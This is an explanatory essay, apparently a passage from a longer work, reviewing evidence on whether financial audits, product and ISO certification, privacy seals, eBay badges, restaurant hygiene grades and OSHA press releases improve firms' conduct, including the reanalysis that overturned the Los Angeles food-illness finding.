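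Cassar also analyzed a Federal Reserve survey of small businesses and found that the link between audits and interest rates shrank and lost statistical significance once he accounted for company size. Interest rates were 1.45 percentage points higher on fixed-rate loans than on floating-rate ones, and 1.30 points higher for companies with mostly non-white owners than for those with mostly white owners. Minnis's data covered neither the type of rate nor the owners' race. If audited and unaudited companies differed even slightly on factors like these, his comparison of their interest rates would be inaccurate.

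Studies that follow the same company over time avoid some of these problems. Minnis had only 31 companies that changed their audit status, but Cassar describes a Korean study with 840, in which borrowing costs fell significantly when companies moved from no audit to an audit. Together with the British evidence, this makes it likely that audits reduce borrowing costs for many companies, though I would not put much weight on any single estimate of the saving.

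Lenders' demand for audits also changes over time. *Economic Growth and Financial Statement Verification* (Lisowsky, Minnis and Sutherland, 2017) found that American banks collected fewer audited accounts from construction companies during the housing boom.

### Do reports of weak controls lead to repairs?

After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress required larger American public companies to have their auditor give an opinion on their internal controls as well as their accounts. The auditor looks for "material weaknesses", flaws that leave a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error. A company can fail this test and still have correct accounts, perhaps because the auditor caught the errors that its own staff missed. In principle, investors can learn about weak controls from the auditor's report before anything has gone wrong.

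It is hard to tell how much investors care about weak financial controls, because companies that have them tend to be smaller and financially weaker, so investors would probably demand a higher return from them anyway. *Internal Control Weakness and Cost of Equity* (Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan, 2007) found that shareholders demanded only a small extra return from companies reporting weaknesses, and that it disappeared after adjusting for such differences. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues, 2009) looked at companies whose auditors changed their verdict on the controls, including companies that had repaired a weakness. It found that the return shareholders demanded changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points after the new verdict.

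The second approach is more convincing because it compares each company with its own past. But a company that repairs its controls may also hire a new finance director and pay down its debts in the same year, and investors would welcome those changes too. Some companies clearly made repairs after a bad report, but these comparisons can't show how many would have done so if the report had stayed private.

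The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases in which people defrauded their own employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of the victims changed their controls after the fraud. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with smaller losses and faster detection. This is weak evidence that the controls work, since organisations that adopt them may be more careful in other ways. The survey may also understate the benefit, because a control that prevents a fraud altogether leaves no case to report.

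### How much fraud do auditors find?

External auditors were the first to detect 2% of the 2,402 frauds in the ACFE survey, although 83% of the victims had external audits of their accounts. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, cites a similar figure for external auditors, 3%, from the survey's previous edition.

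Most of these frauds were not the kind that an audit of the accounts is meant to find. Nine in ten cases involved the theft or misuse of an employer's assets, and the median loss was $104,000, well under the wholesaler's materiality threshold. Only 6% involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud on which it is fair to judge auditors, and the median loss in those cases was $1 million. The survey also leaves out frauds that never happened because someone feared the auditor. The 2% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether audits are worth their price, but it does show that an employer worried about theft should set up a good way for staff to report it.

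Many people expect more from an audit than auditors promise, and accountants call this difference the "expectation gap". An opinion article in Fortune (2020) argued that the public looks to accountants as watchdogs against fraud, and that Congress could end their exclusive right to perform audits if they kept failing.

Public confusion explains only part of the gap. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator, reminded auditors of their duty to look for fraud that makes the accounts materially wrong. AS 1000 now opens with a statement that auditors have a fundamental obligation to protect investors. When the PCAOB proposed that standard, the Center for Audit Quality (2023) objected that parts of it would expand auditors' responsibilities and confuse investors about how much assurance they were getting. Audit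 firms have an interest in keeping their duties narrow, since wider ones bring more work and more lawsuits. But they are right that describing the auditor's role in grander terms doesn't increase what an auditor can learn from a sample of 60 invoices.

### Three banks with clean opinions

In early 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank collapsed within weeks of publishing accounts on which KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had given clean opinions. KPMG finished its audit of Silicon Valley Bank 14 days before the bank collapsed, as depositors tried to withdraw more than $140 billion within 48 hours.

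*This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by Democratic staff on the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, concludes that KPMG had known for years about the problems that led each bank to fail, and had ignored them or explained them away. The staff investigated for 28 months and obtained more than 400,000 pages of documents. The report also questions KPMG's independence, because the firm had audited each bank for decades and at least 11 people with key roles in the 2022 audits had earlier ties to KPMG or to the bank they were auditing. These are the findings of one party's staff, and no court has tested them.

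In March 2023, after the first two collapses, KPMG said that it stood behind its audits and that an audit opinion cannot account for unexpected events that occur after the auditor signs it.

The three cases differ too much for a single verdict. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. US accounting rules let a bank record bonds at about what it paid for them if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. The bank did this in its 2022 annual report, but it also gave the bonds' market value, which was about $15 billion lower. That loss was nearly as large as the bank's equity of about $16 billion. Anyone who read the notes to the accounts could see it, so the clean audit opinion was not misleading on this point. People who took the opinion to mean that the bank was safe had misunderstood what an audit is for.

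KPMG's going-concern judgment is harder to defend. Auditors have to judge whether a company is likely to survive the next year, and the subcommittee's staff list at least six threats to Silicon Valley Bank's survival that KPMG knew about and did not acknowledge as it finished the audit. It is easier to see how such threats add up after a bank run than before one, and a public warning from a bank's auditor could itself start a run. That risk is a reason for auditors to warn the board and the regulators early and privately, but it doesn't excuse failing to consider the threats at all.

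The Signature Bank case looks most like a failure of the audit itself. According to the subcommittee's staff, KPMG did not independently review a whistleblower's allegation of fraud at the bank, and it dismissed a regulator's report that supported the allegation. Following up signs of fraud is ordinary audit work and doesn't require predicting a bank run, so if the staff are right, the public was not expecting too much of KPMG.

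The case against the clean opinion on First Republic is the weakest. KPMG signed it on 28 February, before Silicon Valley Bank's failure set off a panic that spread to other banks. The staff's main complaint is that, in the weeks that followed, KPMG had doubts about First Republic's ability to survive and did not tell the bank's board. Investors could not have learned of those doubts from the opinion, because an audit opinion describes a company's accounts on the day the auditor signs it, and nobody updates it when the company's situation changes.

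## What does an industrial certificate prove?

An industrial certificate shows either that a product met a technical specification or that a company has certain procedures and follows them. At a factory that makes electric kettles, a product certifier boils sample kettles dry, tests the insulation and measures how hot the handles get. A management-system certifier checks that the factory has rules for buying parts, inspecting finished kettles and handling complaints, and that the staff follow them, but it may not test any kettles. A factory can follow its rules carefully and still build thousands of kettles to a bad design. Passing the product tests doesn't prove that a factory is well run, because even a disorderly one can produce a few good samples.

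### Testing the product

The fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had seen how useful product inspections could be at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. *Engineering Progress* (2016), UL's authorised history, describes how insurers considered refusing to cover the fair because builders had run miles of untried wiring close to flammable walls of jute and plaster. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring, exhibits and fire alarms, and insured the fair partly because of these inspections. Merrill had earlier urged a Boston insurers' association to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the association had refused. After the fair, insurers and some equipment makers backed a laboratory in Chicago to do this.

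An inspection protects people only from the hazards it covers. Merrill was looking for electrical risks, but twelve firemen died in a cold-storage building at the fair, most of them when a badly designed smokestack collapsed.

A laboratory test also covers only the units tested. A manufacturer could pass with a carefully built sample and then switch to cheaper parts. In 1905 UL issued its first label for a fire extinguisher and began regular inspections at the maker's plant. According to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a short history of the company, UL soon inspected production of every consumer product it approved. Some manufacturers were slow to accept this. The makers of rubber-covered wire united behind factory inspections and labels only after five years of discussion, according to an early account in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 49.00*.

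Factory visits leave some doubt about a product's safety. An inspector sees only some of the units, and a product can meet every requirement of a standard and still have a hazard that the standard doesn't cover.

The CE mark, which many products must carry to be sold in the European Union, is a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets the EU rules that apply to it. For many lower-risk products, the manufacturer can run its own tests, compile a technical file and sign the declaration without any outside check. National authorities can ask for the file later and order unsafe products off the market. For higher-risk products, an independent "notified body", which a national government has judged competent, must assess the product or how the company makes it. A company can generally declare the conformity of an ordinary wheelchair itself, but a pacemaker needs a notified body, whose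 four-digit number appears beside the mark.

A shopper who doesn't know about the number could easily assume that an outside expert has tested everything with a CE mark. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the EU requirements behind the mark "may or may not include product safety", and it does not accept the mark as proof that equipment is safe for American workplaces. A self-declaration still has some value, because the manufacturer is legally responsible if it is false. But honest and dishonest manufacturers can both sign one easily, so it does little to distinguish them.

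### Who asks for the mark?

Manufacturers pay for testing when someone they depend on requires it. Insurers can refuse to cover a building full of untested equipment. Many large retailers won't stock uncertified electrical goods, since a fire could bring lawsuits and bad publicity.

Regulators can create demand for certification without any power over manufacturers. OSHA requires certification by a recognised private laboratory for 39 types of product used at work, including many kinds of electrical equipment. It has authority only over employers, but an inspector who finds an uncertified machine can penalise the employer who bought it. Employers therefore look for certified machines, and manufacturers who want their business pay a laboratory for certification. The laboratory must be independent of both manufacturers and employers, and it must inspect production as well as samples.

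This arrangement suits credence goods, because the workers who use a machine don't have to judge the wiring or know what the standard requires. Its weakness is that manufacturers have little reason to pay extra for the most demanding laboratory, since OSHA treats every laboratory it recognises for a given standard as capable of applying it and does not rank them.

### Certifying procedures

The best-known management-system standards are ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for the environment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes both, but separate certifiers audit organizations and issue the certificates.

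Under ISO 9001, managers set measurable goals for quality, decide how staff should do the work, keep records, and find and fix the causes of failures. The auditor reads the records, questions employees and watches some of the work. A certificate usually lasts three years, and auditors make shorter visits during that time. The standard requires a company to meet its customers' requirements and the law, but it does not set a maximum rate of faulty products. One kettle factory might aim for one faulty kettle in 10,000 and another for one in 500, and both could qualify if they measured their results and acted when they missed their targets.

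ISO 14001 takes the same approach to environmental harm. A company works out how its activities affect the environment, identifies its legal duties, commits to preventing pollution, and sets targets. The standard contains no emission limits of its own, so a steelworks and an insurance office can both hold the certificate. The certificate therefore doesn't show which of two steelworks pollutes less, and finding out requires emissions data.

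Procedures are still worth checking. A product test covers one design, whereas good procedures should carry over to next year's design, which nobody can test yet. Procedures also matter for work that is hard to test in advance, such as a repair service or a one-off piece of machinery. But the buyer has to trust that the procedures lead to good results and that staff follow them when no auditor is there.

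### Better firms, or firms that got better?

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and compared those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business in the following years. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

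Certification may have improved these companies, or better companies may have been more likely to seek it. The second explanation alone can produce a large gap. Suppose 50 firms have good managers and a 4% chance each of failing, and another 50 have poor managers and a 12% chance each. Forty of the well-managed firms and ten of the others get certificates, which change nothing about how they work. The expected failure rate is 5.6% among certified firms and 10.4% among the rest.

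Matching reduces this problem by comparing firms that look alike in the data, but the data may not show how able or ambitious the managers are. A company that expects to close soon is also unlikely to spend money on a certificate. Growth may also come from large customers that buy only from certified suppliers. A company that gets certified to win such a customer will grow faster even if its products are no better than before.

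A buyer choosing a supplier may not care whether certification improves firms or good firms are just more likely to get certified, because the certificate helps identify good firms either way. The difference should matter a great deal to a government considering compulsory certification. As with compulsory audits, a compulsory certificate would no longer show which firms wanted it, so its only benefit would be any improvement it caused. Levine and Toffel's results are encouraging about voluntary certification, but they are weak evidence for a mandate.

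### How a lax seal attracts bad applicants

Selection can also work in the wrong direction, with less trustworthy companies more likely to seek certification. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million of the most popular websites, some of which displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. Edelman judged the sites' behavior using automated tests by another company, SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor entered a fresh email address in each site's sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's software on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

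| Group of sites | Number of sites | Share rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Here, about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. The association held after adjustment for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail the tests.

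Bad sites may be keener to buy a seal because it is worth more to sites that customers don't already trust. Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year. A famous shop that customers already trust gains only $5,000 from it. An unknown site gains $20,000, whether it is honest or secretly sells its users' email addresses. If the certifier barely checks, both unknown sites buy the seal and the famous shop doesn't. If the certifier checks properly, the dishonest site must stop selling addresses to qualify. If those sales are worth $30,000, the dishonest site won't apply, but the honest unknown site still will.

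TRUSTe's checks were closer to the lax kind. Edelman reports that it relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not require any member to change anything in response. Its membership also got worse. None of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had only recent ratings, so this comparison assumes that sites' practices had not changed. The decline fits the theory that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit until visitors noticed the change.

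Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's ratings did not measure what TRUSTe promised to check. TRUSTe's rules allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week, and testers who gave their address to one certified site got 485 a week. TRUSTe could therefore have applied its rules correctly and still certified sites that most visitors would want to avoid. That would make its checks look less careless, but the seal would be no more useful to visitors who took it as a sign of general good conduct.

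In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every site it certified had to make changes first. These figures don't rule out adverse selection, since a certifier can reject the worst applicants and still certify a group that is worse than average. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, later approved a settlement of its complaint that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. In 1999 the agency had endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

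A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an association that handles complaints about companies, and to have a satisfactory record there. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Few sites joined, and BBBOnLine eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants. A certifier that depends on fees can lose business by being strict, even if its seal is more reliable.

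### Where to set the pass mark

Raising a pass mark can increase the average quality of both certified and uncertified goods. Among the five sellers whose goods are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, a pass mark of 60 gives certified goods an average value of 80 and uncertified goods an average of 30. Raising the pass mark to 80 lifts those averages to 90 and 40, because the seller at 60 moves from the bottom of the certified group to the top of the uncertified one. If buyers pay the average for each group, that seller's price drops from 80 to 40, while the other four sellers each get 10 more.

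In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on eBay. In 2009 eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that added limits on poor ratings and complaints, and the share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%. The new rules were the same for all goods, but across roughly 400 product categories, the share of badge holders who stood to lose their badge ranged from under 10% to as much as 50%. The researchers compared the harder-hit categories with the rest. They measured quality by the share of all a seller's transactions that led to positive feedback, because the public scores were nearly all perfect.

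A 10% larger drop in badges led to about 1.2% more new sellers in a category during the first three months, but this effect had faded after six. The new sellers were also better on average, most clearly among the best fifth, and this improvement lasted through the first year. The theory also predicts more very bad newcomers, since they can now be mistaken for decent sellers who have lost their badges. The 2019 estimates for the worst sellers point in that direction but are not statistically significant.

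Existing sellers mostly behaved as before. In the first six months, the clearest improvement came from those who lost the badge and regained it within three months. The stricter badge seems to have worked more by attracting different sellers than by reforming existing ones. Prices moved roughly as in the five-seller example, rising for sellers who kept the badge and for those who never had one, and falling slightly for those who lost it. Using auctions, Hui and colleagues roughly estimate that buyers' gains from trade rose by about 2%. But eBay also gave the new badge holders lower fees and better places in its search results, so some of these effects may not come from the information in the badge.

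Buyers seem to respond to a certification badge itself. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2013) compared listings on eBay's British site in which the same seller offered the same item with and without the badge. The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7%. The increase was 11% in categories where badges were rarest and 4% where they were most common, which gives certifiers a reason to limit how many they award.

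How high to set a certificate's standard depends on whether buyers most need to find the best sellers or avoid the worst. A high standard suits a market where buyers want excellence and can avoid uncertified sellers. In the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), Hui points out that a ride-hailing service doesn't need superstar drivers, so it may do better with a lower standard that excludes only the very worst. The same reasoning applies to safety. If only outstanding firms can pass, customers can't tell a dangerous firm from an adequate one, because neither has a certificate. A compulsory minimum standard would screen out the dangerous firms, and a voluntary higher grade could still reward the best.

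To make firms improve, a certifier needs a pass mark that many of them narrowly miss. Firms that already meet it have no reason to do more, and those far below it may decide that the certificate isn't worth the effort.

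## Does publishing the results make firms improve?

A pass mark gives a firm a reason to improve only if someone reacts to the result, and publication lets outsiders penalise a firm for a bad one. Researchers have found that restaurants, factories, water utilities and mines improved after their records were publicised, although the most famous of these findings has not held up.

### Who has to read the result?

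In April 2009 the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 for hazards such as missing guardrails. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017) reports that OSHA issued a press release immediately and the local newspaper ran the story the same day. Several groups of readers could then have cost the plant more money than the fine.

A supermarket whose staff saw the story before renewing the contract could buy its chicken from another plant, if one had chicken to sell. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a maker of flavorings a week after OSHA publicised safety violations there.

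Investors and lenders can put pressure on a plant without caring about its workers, but they must expect the hazards to cost it money, through lawsuits, strikes or lost orders, and be free to sell their shares or charge more for the next loan. A family firm with no debt faces little of this pressure.

The plant's workers could quit, ask for more pay or demand guardrails if they could find other jobs or had a union to bargain for them. Neighbors could object to an expansion, but only if the plant needed planning permission for it or answered to officials they elect.

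OSHA already knew about the hazards, but other agencies, courts and lawyers may learn of a problem only when someone publishes it. They can act on it only if they have a legal power or claim. A published warning can help an injured worker's lawyer show that the managers knew of the danger.

Managers can also react without outside pressure if they learn that similar plants do better and they have the money and authority to catch up. They need figures they can compare with their own to learn this. A manager who reads about a rival's fine may fix the same fault in their own plant before an inspector arrives.

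### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but now they also gave the restaurant a card after each visit. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, while a restaurant below 70 got a card with its actual score. Restaurants had to display the card only in cities that adopted the county's rule. Elsewhere, they received the card but could choose whether to show it.

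In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average score rose from about 75 to 90, but much of that came from changes in the scoring. In July 1997, for example, inspectors stopped deducting points for their overall impression, which added about eight points. After allowing for these changes, they estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, and that voluntary display raised them by 3.25 points, though the restaurants in the voluntary group may have been preparing for a compulsory rule.

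Customers responded to the cards. Before they were introduced, a change in a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C. An A was therefore worth about $13,000 a year more in sales than a B, though less than that in profit.

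Higher scores don't prove that kitchens got cleaner. Every restaurant inspected after 16 January received a card, so there was no ungraded group to compare them with. An unusually large number also scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked violations to spare restaurants a B.

The hospital records were therefore important, because lenient scoring by inspectors would not reduce illness. Hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a statistical model, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards reduced these admissions by 20%. They argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole reduction, so restaurants must have improved too.

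Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grading since the study appeared, according to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader's *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). In 61% of the policy debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness.

### The salmonella outbreak

When Ho and colleagues designed a trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, they assumed that the illness finding was right. But hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much from year to year that the researchers would have struggled to detect even a 20% fall. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they re-examined the California data, extending the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and adding illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law.

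The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history struck Southern California in the years before the grade cards. It appears to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch. By 1998 cases had been falling for several years, including in counties that did not change their restaurant grading. Between 1997 and 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in neighboring Orange County, which had no grades. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not reached.

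Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. The estimated benefit was almost the same. When they corrected the model and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the benefit disappeared.

The correction mattered because the original analysis used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison and wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, they followed the same trend as food poisoning. On a logarithmic scale, where 0.1 is roughly 10%, food-related admissions fell by 0.19 both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the rest of the region. These figures show almost no effect from the cards. But if both types of illness are given one average trend for the rest of Southern California, a fall of 0.05, Los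 Angeles appears to have about 0.15 less food poisoning than expected and 0.14 more of the other illnesses. Adding these gaps together produces an apparent benefit of nearly 0.3.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that food-related hospital admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have benefited the whole region.

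Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) replied in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the decline in illness had begun in 1994 and extended over 55,000 square miles. Any benefit from the grade cards should also have appeared in Los Angeles first and grown slowly, since inspectors had more than 20,000 restaurants to visit. But the model's estimated effect was the same size all over Southern California within the first three months of 1998, so the egg ranch is a much better explanation for the decline.

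So there is no good evidence that the grades reduced illness in Los Angeles. They may still have done so, because the margin of error in one of Ho and colleagues' main comparisons runs from roughly an 18% fall to a 22% rise. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, which still stand. But the hospital data were the strongest evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, and without them it is hard to tell how much of the 4.4-point rise in scores came from better hygiene and how much from inspectors being more lenient.

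*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants, also found that customers respond to hygiene scores. When the review site Yelp posted the city's scores, signs of interest in low-scoring restaurants, such as looking up directions, fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst ones cut interest by a further 9%. Yelp already showed the scores without the alert, so the further drop came from making the bad ones more noticeable. Restaurants that had an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

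### Naming the worst offenders

Grades cover every restaurant, but OSHA issued press releases only about firms with very large fines. In May 2009 the agency told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. The agency's director at the time, David Michaels, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

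*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020), the published version of the 2017 draft, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably little worse than one fined $39,000, but it was much more likely to get a press release. OSHA did not disclose the cutoff, so firms could not aim to stay just below it. Johnson then looked at nearby workplaces in the same industry, where people were most likely to see the story in a local newspaper or trade magazine. Johnson measured violations using inspections OSHA had planned in advance, to avoid counting inspections that the publicity had provoked.

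A press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. The effect shrank with distance but was detectable up to 50 kilometers away. These workplaces also had fewer deaths and other serious accidents that required an OSHA visit. This is reassuring after the dispute over restaurant grades, because a death is harder for an inspector to overlook than a missing guardrail.

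Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The 2017 draft reported the same 73% improvement but estimated the equivalent as "at least 40" inspections, so the comparison depends heavily on the method of calculation. The 73% is uncertain too. Regional offices did not apply the rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. Johnson therefore had to scale up a much smaller difference between firms on either side of the cutoff, which also scales up any error. The estimate also describes publicity about firms with fines near $40,000, and publicity about milder offences might have less effect.

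Managers may have improved compliance because they feared a reaction from workers, customers or OSHA. Johnson's evidence points mainly to workers. Compliance improved where unions were strong, even at non-union workplaces, but not where unions were weak. If managers had only become more afraid of inspectors, we would expect some improvement in both places. However, areas with strong unions differ in other ways, and *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2022), a set of slides on the research, also reports a larger effect where local newspapers were healthy.

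Workers can also turn to the regulator. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that employee tips rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry after a press release. The increase was larger when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing program, and the extra tips led to more inspections and more detected violations. Employers might therefore fear their workers partly because workers can bring in an inspector. A third-hand report is consistent with this. Duke's account quotes Johnson as saying that company lawyers told OSHA's former director that their clients worried more about a press release than about the fine.

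The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) points out that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken such publicity. A press release has little effect in a town where there is no newspaper to print it and workers aren't in a position to complain.

### Readers who cannot switch

Most households can't switch water suppliers the way diners can switch restaurants. In 1996 Congress required American water utilities to send customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined 517 utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Large utilities, which had to mail the reports directly to customers, reduced their violations by 30 to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

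Customers who couldn't leave could still complain to the utility or to local officials, and managers may have wanted to avoid mailing thousands of people a notice that their water had violated standards. The results can't separate these motives. The comparison also relies on differences between large and small utilities, and large ones may have improved more easily for other reasons, such as having more money for new equipment. Utilities generally collect their own water samples, so recorded violations are an imperfect measure of tap water quality.

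Mine safety offers a cleaner test of whether it matters where people see information. The US mine-safety regulator already published inspection and injury records for individual mines on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required mine owners that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in those reports, which executives sign and investors read.

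*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests the companies gave up some output for safety and did not just improve their paperwork.

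It is unclear whether investors pushed for the change or executives acted because they disliked seeing the figures in their own reports. The timing also makes it uncertain whether reporting caused the change. In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, owned by a publicly traded company. Publicly traded mining companies may have faced more pressure than private ones afterwards, regardless of what they had to report.

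| Study | What became public or more visible | Who probably reacted | Size of effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Leslie, restaurants | A hygiene grade in the window | Diners | Scores up 5.3%; revenue up 5.7% with an A | Inspectors may have become lenient; the fall in illness did not hold up |
| Johnson, workplaces | Press releases about large fines | Workers, and managers nearby | 73% fewer violations within 5 km | Scaled up from a small difference; depends on unions |
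| Bennear and Olmstead, water | An annual report mailed to customers | Customers, officials or managers | 30–44% fewer violations | Large and small utilities differ |
| Christensen and colleagues, mines | Safety records repeated in financial reports | Investors or executives | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% | Listed companies may have faced more pressure after a disaster |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show that press releases work seven times as well as financial reports. Famous studies also tend to be those that found an effect. Ho and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed. They cite a study of American nursing homes in which published ratings led patients to choose better homes, but only minimally.

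### When disclosure works

Supporters of disclosure often treat the restaurant grade card as the ideal because it is simple, lets diners compare restaurants on the same street, and is visible when they choose where to eat. Ho and colleagues note that even scholars who called mandatory disclosure a "spectacular failure" once cited the Los Angeles cards as an example of effective simplification.

Those features matter most when many people make quick, small decisions. A diner won't look up an inspection report before buying a sandwich. Investors and union officials have more time and more at stake, so they can use a longer document, and the water and mining reports were neither simple nor designed for shoppers. In the more successful cases, a bad result was hard for the firm to ignore because it threatened lost sales, trouble with staff or public embarrassment.

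Comparisons also require inspectors to apply the same standard. Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), covered more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that New York's inspectors scored so differently that the city's grades were unreliable. If one inspector would give a kitchen 92 and another would give it 86, the letter in the window partly depends on who visited. Customers who discover this have good reason to ignore the grade, and an owner may decide to hope for a more lenient inspector instead of cleaning.

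Grades also work less well when buyers want different things. Leslie gives the example of health plans, where some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Leslie also expected health plans to focus on whatever the grade measured.

### A full report, a grade or a bare pass?

Suppose four restaurants score 98, 91, 89 and 72 under the Los Angeles system. If the county published only whether each restaurant had reached 70, all four would pass. Diners would learn that none was terrible, and the restaurant at 72 would gain nothing by improving.

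With letter grades, the four restaurants get A, A, B and C. The restaurant at 89 now has a strong reason to gain one more point. The one at 91 gains nothing by reaching 98, and the one at 98 could drop eight points and keep its A.

Publishing exact scores would reward restaurants for every point they gained, if diners paid attention to small differences. But diners may not know whether a 91 is meaningfully better than an 89, and it may not be if inspectors score inconsistently.

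Even an exact score doesn't show which violations the inspector found. Only a full report does. In the Los Angeles system of 1998, inspectors deducted five points for food at the wrong temperature, five for badly washed utensils, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. A restaurant with food at the wrong temperature and badly washed utensils would score 90 and get an A. So would one with food at the wrong temperature, signs of cockroaches and a dirty toilet.

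Few diners would read that report, but an insurer, a journalist or a rival restaurant might. The county could post the letter grade in the window and the list of violations online, so that customers in a hurry could use the grade and anyone with more time could check whether it was deserved.

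## How do firms game a published test?

A restaurant one point short of an A can fix whichever fault takes the least effort, even if another fault is more likely to make diners ill. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains more generally why rewarding the easily measured parts of a job draws effort away from the rest. One of its examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores, which critics argued would lead teachers to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

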